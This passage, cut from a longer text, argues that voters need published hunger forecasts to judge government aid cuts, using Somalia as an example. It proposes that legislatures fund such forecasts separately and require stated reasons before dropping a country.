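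The reply also depends on voters being able to see the warnings. An American government may lawfully decide to send less food to Somalia, and voters may agree. But if the government also stops publishing the hunger forecasts, voters can't judge how much hunger that decision is likely to cause. A legislature could reduce this risk by funding the forecasts for several years at a time, separately from the aid, and requiring the government to publish its reasons before it drops a country from the forecasts.
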